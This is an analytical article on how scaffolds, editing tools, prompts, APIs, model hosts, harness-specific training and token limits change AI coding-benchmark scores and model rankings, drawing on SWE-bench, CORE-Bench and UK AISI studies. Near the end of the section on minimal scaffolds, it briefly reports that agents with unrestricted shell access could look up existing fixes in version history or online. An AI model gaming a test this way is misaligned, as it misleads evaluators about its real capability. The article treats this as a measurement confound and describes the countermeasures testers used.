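| Model | Command line only | Codex | Developer's reported score |
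|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

With only a command line, the Claude models roughly matched or beat Anthropic's own figures, while all three OpenAI models fell short of OpenAI's. CAIS found a larger gap for GPT-5, 25%. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points on the command line, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' reported scores, though the two companies used different protocols.

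Within CAIS's own runs, only two OpenAI models, mini and nano, switched order, and the reversal is too small to mean much. As in METR's comparisons, the switch to Codex changed more than the tools. Part of the difference may also come from developers training models on their own tools.

### Epoch AI's differences of 11% and 15%

In its newsletter article on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch concludes that no other choice in the setup affects performance as much.

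The article's text does not name the scaffolds behind these figures, give the scores or report whether any models changed rank. For the effect of scaffolds, it refers readers to Brand and Denain's review, which came out in June 2025, before either model existed. The two figures are therefore evidence that scores changed, but they cannot establish that the ranking did.

The two figures don't show how much the gap between the models changed. Assuming both are in percentage points and come from the same two scaffolds, the gap changed by 4 points if both models did better in the same scaffold, and by 26 points if each did better in a different one.

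In the review's older but more specific figures, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-Agent and 33.2% in Agentless. If Epoch's tools, which came from SWE-Agent, are close enough to the full scaffold for a rough comparison, R1-0528 led GPT-4o in both setups, by 10 points with the SWE-Agent tools and by about 24 with Agentless.

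Epoch also says that the scaffold matters most for weaker models. CAIS's figures fit this, since Codex raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 points and its smaller versions' scores by 12 to 15. Starace's results on GAIA do not fit it, so the pattern is at best a tendency.

### The February 2026 revision

Epoch replaced its SWE-bench setup in February 2026. The change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records four steps:

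| Date and version | What changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February, 2.0.0 | Major upgrade of the scaffold, the environments and the token limits | Scores improved "significantly", and Epoch reran key models |
| 13 February, 2.0.1 | Newer version of Inspect | None expected |
| 13 February, 2.0.2 | Claude Code and Codex added as scaffolds, OpenAI's new native tools added, and a token count for Google's models corrected | None expected for existing scores |
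| 6 March, 2.0.3 | Tidier rules for giving OpenAI's newer models their native tools | None expected |

The new default scaffold is a simple loop with a command line, an Anthropic-style editor and an OpenAI-style patch tool. Epoch chose the two editing tools because they belong to the two leading APIs for coding models, have public specifications and have barely changed over several model generations. Other developers often adopt them. The model may use up to 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million tokens of text that the API has stored from earlier calls, and the scaffold shows the model how much is left after each turn.

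The correction for Google fixed a small bug that affected only one developer's models. Epoch's software had miscounted the tokens that Google's models spent on reasoning, so the same nominal budget gave them a different actual limit from their rivals'. The bug probably changed no results, because Epoch hadn't yet evaluated any affected models in the new version, and models rarely hit its limits unless they get stuck in a loop.

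### Scores before and after

The change log doesn't give scores from before and after the upgrade. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides the best substitute for the old scores. It reused Epoch's earlier runs on 95 of the tasks. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63 (66%), GPT-5 passed 61 (64%), Claude Opus 4 passed 60 (63%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 51 (54%). METR found that pass rates on this subset were close to those on the full benchmark.

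For the new setup, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, 74% for GPT-5.2 and 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. METR studied none of these three models, so the rise of about 10 points reflects both newer models and a better setup. Anthropic's best model is narrowly ahead of OpenAI's in both versions, but this is only weak evidence that the new setup doesn't reverse their order. Settling this would require scores for the same models in both versions.

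Comparing Epoch AI's results with another tester's is more informative. SWE-bench's developers run all models in a scaffold with only a command line, which they say they don't tune to raise scores. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in their February 2026 results with 76.8% (Willison, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%, according to gu-log's blog post about the same table, *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026).

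All three scores are within about a point of Epoch's, even though Epoch's scaffold has two extra editing tools. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro swap places, but they are only 1 point apart in one test and 1.4 in the other. Epoch uses 484 tasks, which gives a score of about 75% a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so the reversal is most likely noise.

The agreement doesn't extend to developers' own figures. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a second-hand account of Epoch's announcement, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's scaffold, compared with the 76.3% OpenAI had reported.

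SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate the leading models, whichever scaffold a tester uses. The testing company Vals AI stopped running new models on it after three developers' models scored within a percentage point of each other in a command-line scaffold. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. High scores with a plain command line therefore don't prove that tools no longer matter on unfamiliar code.

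### Native tools in a common scaffold

In version 2.0.2, Epoch gave OpenAI's newer models OpenAI's own versions of the patch tool and the command line. OpenAI had introduced this patch tool with GPT-5.1. It accepts the patch as ordinary text, while the older version sends it inside JSON, a structured text format in which the model has to write every quotation mark and line break as a special code. Using ordinary text removes a source of malformed edits.

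Some of the tools in Epoch's scaffold now depend on who made the model, but the tasks, the basic loop and the budget are still the same for every model. In the terms used earlier, Epoch gave up some equal treatment to come closer to equal opportunity.

Giving GPT its own patch tool arguably corrects an imbalance, since Claude already had an editor in Anthropic's style. But models from Google, xAI and Moonshot have to use tools designed around two of their competitors' products. Epoch could measure how much this matters by running the newer OpenAI models with and without their native tools, but its page reports no such test.

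The change also complicates comparisons between OpenAI's own models. If gu-log's figure is right, GPT-5.2 scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.1 in Epoch's scaffold. The wording of the change log suggests that only GPT-5.2 had the new tools. If so, some of that improvement may come from the tools.

Requiring identical tools would not solve the problem. Even OpenAI gave its own models different tools in Codex. A 2025 change to Codex's code, *freeform apply_patch tool (#2576)*, moved GPT-5 to the plain-text version but kept the JSON version for gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models, because they can't call tools with plain text. A scaffold that used the same version for both would have to use JSON, and GPT-5 would lose the benefit of the simpler format.

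Adding Claude Code and Codex as separate scaffolds is easier to defend, because Epoch can show their results alongside those from its default scaffold. It still has to keep the setups separate, so the March update added safeguards to stop Epoch's tools from replacing the ones built into Codex. Without those safeguards, a result labelled "Codex" might have come from a mixture of Codex's tools and Epoch's.

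These choices also affect Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which compares 264 models by combining results from 59 benchmarks, including Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores.

### Prompts and answer formats

Prompts seem to matter less than tools for current models, at least on simple tests. Epoch's example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Testers typically run it with one of several public software libraries, each of which words the request differently. Two of the four that Epoch AI compares tell the model to end with "Answer:" and a letter, while another doesn't specify a format. The software then searches the response for the letter. A model gets no credit for a right answer in a form that the search doesn't recognise.

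Epoch ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). Average scores on 198 questions ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions that was not statistically significant. The margin of error around a score of 77% is about 6 points either way, and Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated the same setup.

This is good evidence against a very large effect on gpt-oss, but it can't show that prompts leave rankings unchanged. Epoch lists Gemini 3 Pro at 93% on this test and GPT-5.2 at 91%. A prompt that lowered Gemini's score by three points and didn't affect GPT-5.2's would reverse their order, and 198 questions are too few to detect such an effect reliably.

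A single library can give different models different prompts. OpenAI's simple-evals adds a short introductory message for the company's older models, a long one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none for reasoning models.

In agent tests, a single sentence in the prompt can matter more. Epoch's SWE-bench prompt includes an instruction not to modify the project's tests. Without it, a model might sensibly rename a function throughout the project, including in the tests, and then fail because the graders use the original tests. The instruction helps models that tend to reorganise code, but not those that make the smallest possible change. Epoch's prompt also resembles the ones Anthropic has used for its own models on this benchmark, which may help Claude slightly, though Epoch has not published a test of this.

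### Reasoning lost between calls

Many testers send requests through Chat Completions, an interface that OpenAI designed and many other companies copied, so the same code can work with almost every model. But OpenAI's version drops a model's private reasoning between calls, as Coffey and Mital explain. After each tool call, the model has a record of its actions but not of the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, keeps the reasoning.

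OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench from this switch, with the same prompt and setup. Coffey and Mital report 5% for GPT-5 on tau-bench, in which a model has to help a simulated customer by using a company's tools. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, found much larger differences for its M2 model when it kept the earlier reasoning instead of discarding it:

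| Benchmark | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |
| xBench | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 |
| GAIA | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 |
| BrowseComp | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 |
| Tau² (a successor to tau-bench) | 64 | 87 | 23 |

Epoch attributes the 23-point difference to using MiniMax's own interface rather than standard Chat Completions. But the figure measures the effect of losing the model's reasoning, so a tester who preserved the reasoning some other way should get most of the benefit. The effect on SWE-bench is small, perhaps because a model can reread the code and rerun the tests, while in a customer-service conversation it has less to reconstruct its plan from. Both companies made these measurements themselves, and both want developers to use their interfaces.

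If the figures are roughly right, using Chat Completions would lower GPT-5's score on a customer-service test by about 5 points and MiniMax-M2's by about 23. Using the same code for both would then shift the gap between them by about 18 points, though the companies used different versions of the test. Claude might lose nothing if the tester used Anthropic's own interface, which lets the scaffold send earlier reasoning back. Claude would have only some of its usual features if the tester instead used Anthropic's imitation of Chat Completions.

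The Decoder reports that the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Claude's interface already had. OpenAI says it has traced surprisingly low scores on other public benchmarks to the same loss of reasoning.

A tester can't fully solve this with neutral code, because OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning hidden. Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API* that the new interface, Responses, exists mainly to hide it. Coffey and Mital list competition among the reasons for not revealing it. A scaffold can pass the reasoning along in encrypted form or let OpenAI store it, but can't read, shorten or summarise it, as it could an open model's reasoning. Responses also doesn't let testers request several replies at once, which made METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use more tokens.

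### Who runs the model

Testers can use GPT or Claude through its developer, but anyone may host an open model such as Kimi K2, and some hosts do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score varied between providers.

Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised length. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, failed to pass the reasoning setting for gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. In this experiment, Epoch counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers. For its published scores, it normally reruns the test until the errors are gone.

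Newer models had more of these problems than established ones, which puts open models at a particular disadvantage in the first weeks after release, when testers most want to rank them. Testers could avoid many of the faults by using the developer's own service, but Epoch notes that these services often give weaker guarantees of data security. A tester with secret questions might therefore run GPT through OpenAI but Kimi through a third party instead of its developer, Moonshot. The tester would use the same code and security rule for both models, but only Kimi's score would depend on how well a company other than its developer runs it.

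## Models trained to work in their developer's own scaffold

Several developers now train their coding models inside a scaffold, sometimes the same one they sell. These models have had plenty of practice with one set of tools and perhaps none with the tester's. This mismatch is harder to fix than bad hosting, which a tester can avoid by switching providers.

### How training can tie a model to a scaffold

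In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training then makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. For a coding model, every attempt runs in some scaffold, and automatic tests decide whether it succeeded. GRPO, a widely used method, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

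Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times. It succeeds twice, earning a reward of 1 each time, and fails six times, earning 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the text from the successful attempts more likely and that from the failed ones less likely.

That text includes both the reasoning that found the bug and the command that edited the file, and the same reward applies to both. If four of the failures came from badly formatted edits, much of what the model learns from this task is how to use the scaffold's editing tool. That will help on later tasks in the same scaffold, but not in scaffolds where the editing tool works differently.

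The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a Chinese coding model, warns about other ways a model can become dependent on its scaffold. It may come to depend on the order in which the scaffold presents earlier work, and do worse in a scaffold that uses a different order. It may also rely on the scaffold to control when it reflects and stops, and then fail to plan in a scaffold that leaves those decisions to the model.

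Training a model in several scaffolds should make it rely less on its developer's own, but the result may depend on how the developer compares attempts. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, consider a task that a model always solves in scaffold A and never solves in scaffold B. If the developer compares attempts only within each scaffold, all the attempts in a group score the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If the developer pools the attempts, the successes in A get a positive advantage, but the behaviour this reinforces may work only with A's tools.

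### What developers disclose

OpenAI trains its Codex models in Codex, its own scaffold. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Gabriel Chua, who wrote that the models are "trained in the presence of the harness" and learn tool use and context compaction there. Willison had not seen anyone at OpenAI acknowledge this before.

The AI company Poolside does the same with its Laguna models. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning runs in the scaffold that Poolside's customers use, so any change to the product also changes the training. At another stage of training, Poolside tries to limit the models' dependence on this scaffold by including example runs from three outside scaffolds (OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). It keeps each scaffold's own subagents, compaction and reminders in these examples to expose the models to varied ways of working.

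KAT-Coder's developers vary the scaffold during reinforcement learning. They use mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, to get a clean training signal, and add other scaffolds that cut, compress or reorganise earlier work. Le and colleagues report that Moonshot also varied the scaffold's configuration when it trained Kimi K3.

The evidence about Anthropic is less direct. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a search test and mentions the form in which Claude received search results during training. This shows that Anthropic trains Claude with specific tools, but not that it trained Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

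*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that ties the model and scaffold even more closely together by changing the scaffold while the model trains. A second model looks for recurring problems in the first model's attempts and proposes changes to the tools. The resulting agent beat one trained with GRPO in OpenHands on all three benchmarks. If developers adopt such methods, an outside tester's scaffold will resemble the training setup even less.

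### Telling training apart from a better scaffold

If Claude scores 10 points higher in Claude Code than in a tester's scaffold, Claude Code might be the better scaffold overall, in which case GPT would gain from it too. A tester can check by running both models in both Claude Code and Codex. If each model does better in its own developer's scaffold, the scaffold's effect depends on the model, and one scaffold being better overall can't explain that.

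*Skill Roulette* (2026) uses this crossed design. It runs Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code, Codex and two scaffolds not tied to a model developer, OpenCode and Pi. But it measures how often the agents invoke skills (files of instructions for particular jobs), not how many tasks they complete.

Even if a model clearly does better in its own developer's scaffold, training might not be the reason, since technical problems could make other developers' models fail there. *kw-bench* (2026) examined why Claude Code and Codex performed poorly with a model from another developer. Claude Code turned PDF files into page images, on the assumption that the model could see as well as Claude. Codex's patch and search tools used a format that the test's connection to the model did not support, so the model could not call them. Both scaffolds also returned far more text to the model than the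 independent ones did. Claude Code returned 6.78 million characters and Codex 3.75 million, compared with 291,000 for OpenCode.

Training the same model in different scaffolds gives a cleaner answer. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) started from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and trained two versions with the same tasks and method. One practised only in a scaffold named ZeroClaw, the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. Their scores on ClawEval, a set of agent tasks, were:

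| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw raised the score by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw but only 4.6 in Codex, so most of the gain did not carry over. The two trained versions scored 2.5 points apart in ZeroClaw and 15.7 apart in Codex. They differ only in the scaffolds they trained in, so this is good evidence that training can create a model-scaffold interaction.

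*OpenForgeRL* attributes the better results to the greater variety of tool calls. But no version was trained in Codex alone, so direct practice with Codex's tools could explain the gain just as well. The starting model also did badly in Codex, which left plenty of room for improvement. A leading model that already handles many tool formats would probably gain less.

Le and colleagues found much smaller effects. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters in four scaffolds, and its average score on SWE-bench Verified rose by less than one point, which could be chance. Nor did it clearly improve in a fifth scaffold that wasn't used in training. Averaged over six versions of the model, including one without this training, the score was 9.3% in OpenHands and 2.1% in Aider. One scaffold can therefore suit a model far better than another even when reinforcement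 learning has contributed almost nothing. But a model this weak has few successes to learn from, so the study can't show how much a stronger model would learn from this training.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

The best-known case of a home advantage comes from CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that compares agents on many benchmarks, ran each model in CORE-Agent, a scaffold it had built for this test. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran four Claude models in Claude Code. HAL's team checked his results and published them in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives the exact scores:

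| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

When the scaffold was switched from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, Opus 4.5's score nearly doubled and the cost of its run fell from $169 to $87. Opus 4.1 fell from first of the four models to last.

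Each score comes from a single run, and the scores move in steps of 2.2 points, which implies about 45 tasks. Opus 4.1 therefore solved only four fewer tasks in Claude Code. It also scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent when HAL gave it a larger reasoning budget, so the drop may be ordinary variation. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is too large to dismiss in the same way.

Corrected grading then raised Opus 4.5's score from 77.8% to 95.5%. The original grading had rejected some correct answers over rounding differences and others because the question was ambiguous. HAL's team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight such tasks and removed a ninth task that nobody could reproduce any longer. Two-thirds of the rise from 42.2% to 95.5% came with the change of scaffold and one-third with the corrections. HAL published a corrected score only for the run in Claude Code. Regrading might have raised the CORE-Agent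 score too, so it is fairer to compare the original scores, 42.2% and 77.8%.

HAL's team was unsure why Claude Code did so much better. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. The two 4.5 models did gain the most, but Sonnet 4, which is not in that series, still gained 13 points. The team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed low-level instructions had helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If so, a strong model from another company should also improve when it is run in a scaffold other than CORE-Agent.

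HAL's CORE-Agent page lists models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek alongside Anthropic's, but only Claude models have results in Claude Code. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.0% in CORE-Agent, about 2 points behind Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code put it 38 points ahead of that Gemini result, but we can't tell how much of the lead would remain if Gemini also had a better scaffold.

The episode still led the HAL team to consider scaffolds suited to particular models. The team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled, so one scaffold would work for every model. It also expects developers to gain an advantage over independent scaffold makers, who can't train the model to fit their software.

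### Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

The evidence for a second widely repeated example is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues cite two SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5: 45.9% in the common scaffold of Scale AI, the company that made the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The first score matches the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The second comes from Morph, the company behind a search tool for coding agents, and appears in neither that leaderboard nor Anthropic's system card. According to Joobandi's *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (2026), Augment Code, which sells a competing agent named Auggie, also tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and got a lower score than Morph reported.

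| Source of the score | Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | SWE-agent | 45.9% |
| Joobandi | Claude Code | 49.8% |
| Joobandi | Cursor | 50.2% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2, command line only | 51.4% |
| Anthropic | Not named | 51.6% to 52.0% |
| Joobandi | Auggie | 51.8% |
| Morph, cited by Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | 55.4% |

The two results for Claude Code are almost 6 points apart, so the gain over Scale's scaffold is between 4 and 10 points. Scale's margin of error is 3.6 points either way. With a bare command line, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than in Augment's run of Claude Code. These results suggest that SWE-agent is a relatively poor scaffold for Opus 4.5, but they aren't good evidence that Claude Code has a special advantage.

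GPT-5.2-Codex also did better in OpenAI's own scaffold, scoring 46.5% when Augment ran it in Codex, compared with 41.0% in Scale's test, which used a common scaffold. Opus 4.5 stayed ahead, and its lead changed little, from 4.9 points in the common scaffold to 3.3 when each model ran in its developer's own.

### Moving models in and out of their own scaffolds

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office work, compared three companies' scaffolds with OpenClaw, an independent one. It ran each model first without extra guidance, and then with written skills and a general prompt on how to work. The figures show how many points higher the success rate was in the developer's own scaffold:

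| Model and its developer's scaffold | No guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | +29 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | +17 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | +10 | +5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI | +2 | +2 |

Using each model's own scaffold instead of OpenClaw would raise GPT-5.4 by 12 points relative to Opus 4.6 without guidance, and by 5 points with it. *ClawsBench* concludes that the developers' scaffolds mostly supplied background information that the skills also contained. If so, a tester can remove much of the advantage models get from their own scaffolds by writing better instructions, without having to use those scaffolds. But instructions may also help a model cope with unfamiliar tools, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of training.

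Zhipu's GLM, like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has scored lower in its own developer's scaffold. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran models on 570 cases in Inspect and in scaffolds from their own developers. GLM scored 6.8 points lower in Zhipu's ZCode than in Inspect, while DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's scaffold. Moving both models from Inspect to their developers' scaffolds would shift the gap between them by about 11 points in DeepSeek's favour.

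*DAR* (2026), a study of how well agents apply written rules, found further exceptions. GPT-5.2 got 60% of the study's numerical legal questions right in Terminus-KIRA, an independent scaffold, and did considerably worse in Codex. Three of four Qwen models did best on those questions in Claude Code, which Anthropic did not build for them. The best scaffold for a model may also depend on the task. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi, when run in Codex, did worse than its baseline on a set of 45 programming tasks but better on another benchmark, LOCA-Bench.

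Other studies found almost no difference. METR saw no clear gain from Claude Code or Codex on its own tasks. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in their developers' scaffolds and in OpenCode, using problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two deliberately awkward languages. Switching to OpenCode lowered neither model's score by more than 2 problems out of 80. GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in both scaffolds, which left little room for a difference, but Opus 4.6 solved only 64 in Claude Code and just one or two fewer in OpenCode.

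For *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research institute imec ran Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Each model solved between 28 and 33 of 64 tasks in every scaffold, although GLM cost about twice as much to run in Claude Code as in Codex. This is reassuring for anyone using an open model in a popular scaffold, but imec ran neither model in its own developer's scaffold, so the test could not show whether the models do better there. With only 64 tasks, it could also have missed a difference of several percentage points.

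The most careful null result comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated the runs unchanged. No scaffold led consistently. Where the data were good enough to set an upper limit on the difference between two scaffolds, that limit was 2 to 5 points. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same scaffold.

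The reruns matter because models solve many tasks only some of the time. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two runs in the same scaffold will differ on about 50, with about 25 solved only in the first run and 25 only in the second. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that Qwen solved nearly the same number of programming issues in DeepSeek's scaffold and in SWE-agent, but solved dozens in each that it missed in the other. The scaffolds may suit different tasks, or a rerun in the same scaffold may produce similar differences.

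Liu and Han did find exceptions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. If both differences are relative to the same scaffold, switching from it to OpenCode would change the gap between those two models by more than 20 points. Most pairings of a current model with a popular scaffold seem to work about equally well, but a few work very badly or very well, and a tester can't tell which from the scaffold's name.

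### Whether a minimal scaffold is neutral

Many testers try to avoid the problem by using a minimal scaffold that has only a command line. It includes no developer's special tools, and any coding model has seen a great many shell commands. But some models have been trained more than others to work this way. Poolside trained on example runs from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of this kind, and KAT-Coder's developers ran reinforcement learning in it. Testing their models in mini-SWE-agent is therefore close to testing them in their developers' own scaffolds.

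In CAIS's results, OpenAI's models fell short with a bare command line, while the Claude models did not. One would expect this if OpenAI had trained its models with Codex's tools.

The size of the effect varies even among models from one company. *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores for six models in both SWE-agent and the simpler mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points in the simpler scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7.6. Kimi K2.5 lost 2.4, GLM-4.7 lost 3.8 and MiniMax-M2.1 lost 4.4, while Qwen3-Coder-Next gained 0.5. Sonnet 4.5 ranked second of the six in SWE-agent and last in mini-SWE-agent, although the models below Opus were only a few points apart. An aggregator like Wizwand is a weak source, and on 500 tasks most of these changes are within the margin of error.

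The ranking of two models can also change from one minimal scaffold to another. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 59.1% to 51.9% when Scale ran them in mini-SWE-agent. When CAIS ran them in Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 led by 6.2 points. The gap shifted by more than 13 points, although both scaffolds offer little beyond a command line.

The scaffold may not be the whole cause, because the testers also prepared the tasks differently. CAIS found that agents with an unrestricted command line could look for the fix in a project's version history or online, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub. It also gave each attempt 100 minutes. If one model looks for existing fixes more often than another with the same access, a tester who leaves the history in place will overstate that model's score.

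## Limits on tokens, time and attempts: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

CAIS's limit of 100 minutes per attempt is one way to cap how much work a model may do. Testers also limit tokens, spending, or the number of actions or answers. These caps keep tests affordable, but giving every model the same cap may not be fair, because models use up a budget at different rates and some gain much more than others from a larger one.

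UK AISI has studied this by running models in a simple scaffold with budgets far above the usual ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's most detailed experiment, which compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### Why an equal budget can be unequal

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it, and different developers' tokenizers split the same text differently. If model A's tokens average four characters and model B's average three, a budget of 5 million tokens covers 20 million characters for A but only 15 million for B.

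Wordiness matters even more because most scaffolds send the whole history back to the model at every step. If the budget counts everything the model reads and writes, 5 million tokens last for about 100 steps when each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and about 70 when each adds 2,000. The wordier model may achieve more per step, so it isn't necessarily worse off.

Testers also count tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues count all input, output and reasoning tokens equally. Epoch AI sets separate limits for new text and for text that the API has stored from earlier calls. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, count a stored token as a tenth of a new input token, and an output token as two new input tokens. A model that takes many short steps rereads a lot of stored text, so it uses up its budget much faster under McFadyen and colleagues' rule, which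 counts that text in full, than under the rule in *Agent in a Bottle*.

Prices differ as well. Sonthalia and colleagues gave ten models the same budget of 5 million weighted tokens. A run cost $29 on average with Claude Opus 5 and 81 cents with GLM 5.3 Flash.

### When two models' curves cross

If every model gained equally from a larger budget, the size of the budget wouldn't affect their order. In this hypothetical example, model A starts well and soon levels off, while model B keeps improving:

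| Token budget | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 28% | A by 12 |
| 2 million | 44% | 33% | A by 11 |
| 4 million | 46% | 38% | A by 8 |
| 8 million | 47% | 43% | A by 4 |
| 16 million | 47% | 48% | B by 1 |
| 32 million | 47% | 53% | B by 6 |

A tester who stops at 4 million tokens reports that model A is clearly better, and one who stops at 32 million reports that model B is. If A costs $1 per million tokens and B costs $4, a $32 limit buys 32 million tokens for A but only 8 million for B, and A leads again, by 47% to 43%.

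Sonthalia and colleagues found what looks like a real case of a token limit affecting how models rank. Their agents all ran in OpenCode and had to process millions of items cheaply, for example by training a small model to do the work. One task was to detect documents written by AI, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.822, and Opus 5 came fifth with 0.713. The researchers then repeated every run that had hit the token limit, this time letting it continue. Opus 5 rose to 0.929, well above Gemini's score under the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come last with 0.500, rose to 0.800.

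Each score averages only two runs, so some of the change may be luck. The low scores also reflect poor planning. The agents could check how many tokens remained, yet 21 of the 60 runs across all tasks hit the limit. Eight of those runs, including four by Sol, had not delivered the required file of answers. These failures should count against Sol if a company wants an agent that works within a budget, but not if a tester wants to know what Sol can do.

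### Six models with budgets of up to 30 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They ran all six on five benchmarks in the same ReAct scaffold. Each model had five attempts at every task without feedback, and five more with feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was correct. They also reused results from two sets of UK AISI's hacking tests, which covered a different selection of models.

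Models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and the scaffold used context compaction to keep long attempts going.

The main result is a cumulative success curve, which shows how many attempts have succeeded by the time they have used a given number of tokens:

success at budget t = attempts that reach a correct answer within t tokens ÷ all attempts

Suppose three of ten attempts succeed, after 200,000, 1.5 million and 6 million tokens. The success rate is then 10% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 20% with 2 million and 30% with 10 million. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget, though a model told it had only 1 million tokens might have succeeded using fewer.

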